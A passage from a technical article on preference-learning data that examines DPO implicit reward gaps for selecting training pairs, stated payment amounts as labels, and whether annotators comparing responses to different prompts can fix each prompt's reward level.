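| Centered reward | 0.31 to 0.40 | 0.42 to 0.56 |

Raw rewards better indicate how good a response is, while centered rewards better indicate how much it improves on the alternatives.

### Selecting pairs by their implicit reward gap

Implicit rewards can also rank data from different prompts. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, rank preference pairs by the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. They compute these gaps using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO and the same model before that training, and keep the 10 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps. They then train other models on these pairs.

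The partition function Z(x) and any drift in the level of the DPO model's log-ratios cancel from each gap. Ranking the gaps in one list still assumes that they have the same unit on every prompt.

Qi and colleagues justify the choice by the size of DPO's updates, which shrink as the gap grows. A pair with a gap of 0 gets a weight of 0.5, while one with a gap of 2 gets 0.12. But they rank gaps from most negative to most positive, so a pair with a gap of −2 comes before both, with a weight of 0.88. In such a pair, the DPO model disagrees with the label. If it disagrees with more than 10 percent of a dataset's labels, the 10 percent of pairs selected are all disagreements. Some of these will be difficult cases and others labeling mistakes.

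They tested the method on four datasets of 61,000 to 385,000 pairs. In one test, they trained a reward model and measured its accuracy on RewardBench. In the other, they trained a language model with DPO and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Accuracy, smallest gaps | Accuracy, random 10% | Accuracy, all pairs | Win rate, smallest gaps | Win rate, random 10% | Win rate, all pairs |
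|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat a random tenth of the data every time, so the gaps contain useful information across prompts. The full dataset gave a better reward model in three of the four cases. In DPO training, the selected pairs did about as well as the full dataset or better. But on Skywork a random tenth also beat the full dataset, so part of the advantage there came from using less data.

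People can supply a common unit by saying how much an improvement is worth to them. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing the better response. In one test, labelers also chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the stated amounts favored the labeler's preferred model 90 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for ordinary DPO.

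Payments don't reveal the level, because they too measure only the gap between two responses to the same prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that even complete knowledge of someone's preferences between models would leave a constant undetermined for each prompt. These constants never affect which model is better, because every model has to answer every prompt. Pooled selection can leave prompts out, so it needs more information.

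A limited search found no study that pools the implicit rewards of single responses across prompts. The closest is a test by Oh and colleagues of whether log-ratio scores separate successes from failures on different tasks, but they chose how to combine the token scores task by task. *Reward Auditor* ignores Z(x) because it compares responses to the same prompt. This is the usual reason, but it doesn't apply to a pooled list. Even with an ideally trained policy, a pooled list would favor good responses that the reference policy rarely writes, as in the earlier example, where the proof ranked first and the better recipe second.

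### Data that can fix the level

Ratings fix the level only if annotators use the scale in the same way for every prompt. Differences between prompts made up about 26 percent of the variation in HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings and almost none in HelpSteer2's. The two datasets differ in their responses, annotators and rating procedures, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not tell which difference was responsible. If annotators grade each response against the other one they see for the same prompt, their ratings lose the level much as comparisons do.

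The alternative is to compare responses to different prompts. Bansal and colleagues told annotators to judge each response's accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as an answer to its own prompt. A flawless haiku and flawless medical advice should therefore tie, even if the advice matters far more to its reader. The resulting level measures how well a response answers its prompt, which may not be what a developer wants to select for.

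Comparing responses to different prompts may also produce more reliable labels. Under Sun and colleagues' model of annotators, if rewards within each prompt have a standard deviation of 1, annotators label about 67 percent of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the prompts' average rewards also vary with a standard deviation of 1, they label about 73 percent of different-prompt pairs correctly. The second figure assumes that a reward gap is as easy to see between responses to different prompts as between responses to the same prompt. That is doubtful, since Bansal and colleagues' annotators agreed slightly less often when the prompts differed.

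To test the idea, Sun and colleagues had an existing reward model label 40,000 pairs, with added noise to imitate human mistakes. Reward models trained on pairs from different prompts were better at picking the best of 500 responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was largest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality, and mostly disappeared when their quality was very different.

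These experiments don't show that cross-prompt comparisons improve pooled selection. Picking the best response to one prompt doesn't depend on the overall reward level for that prompt, and a model, not people, made the judgments. If that model learned only from same-prompt comparisons, its labels would also carry over any arbitrary offsets it had between prompts.

Real judgments cost money, but they need only one response to each prompt. Bansal and colleagues paid $720 for 2,000 human comparisons, some within prompts and some across them, and $100 for about 50,000 comparisons by ChatGPT. On pairs from different prompts, ChatGPT agreed with the human labels 60 percent of the time for summaries and 71 percent for user questions, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

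Some training methods assume, without asking annotators, that the winning response to one prompt is better than the losing response to another. RPO, as Bansal and colleagues describe it, contrasts responses on this basis. But their annotators preferred the winner in only about half of such pairs.

Linking 10,000 prompts into one connected set would take at least 9,999 cross-prompt comparisons. Estimating each prompt's level separately would take many more, because a single choice shows which response someone prefers but not by how much. A network needs fewer comparisons if what it learns from some prompts carries over to the rest.
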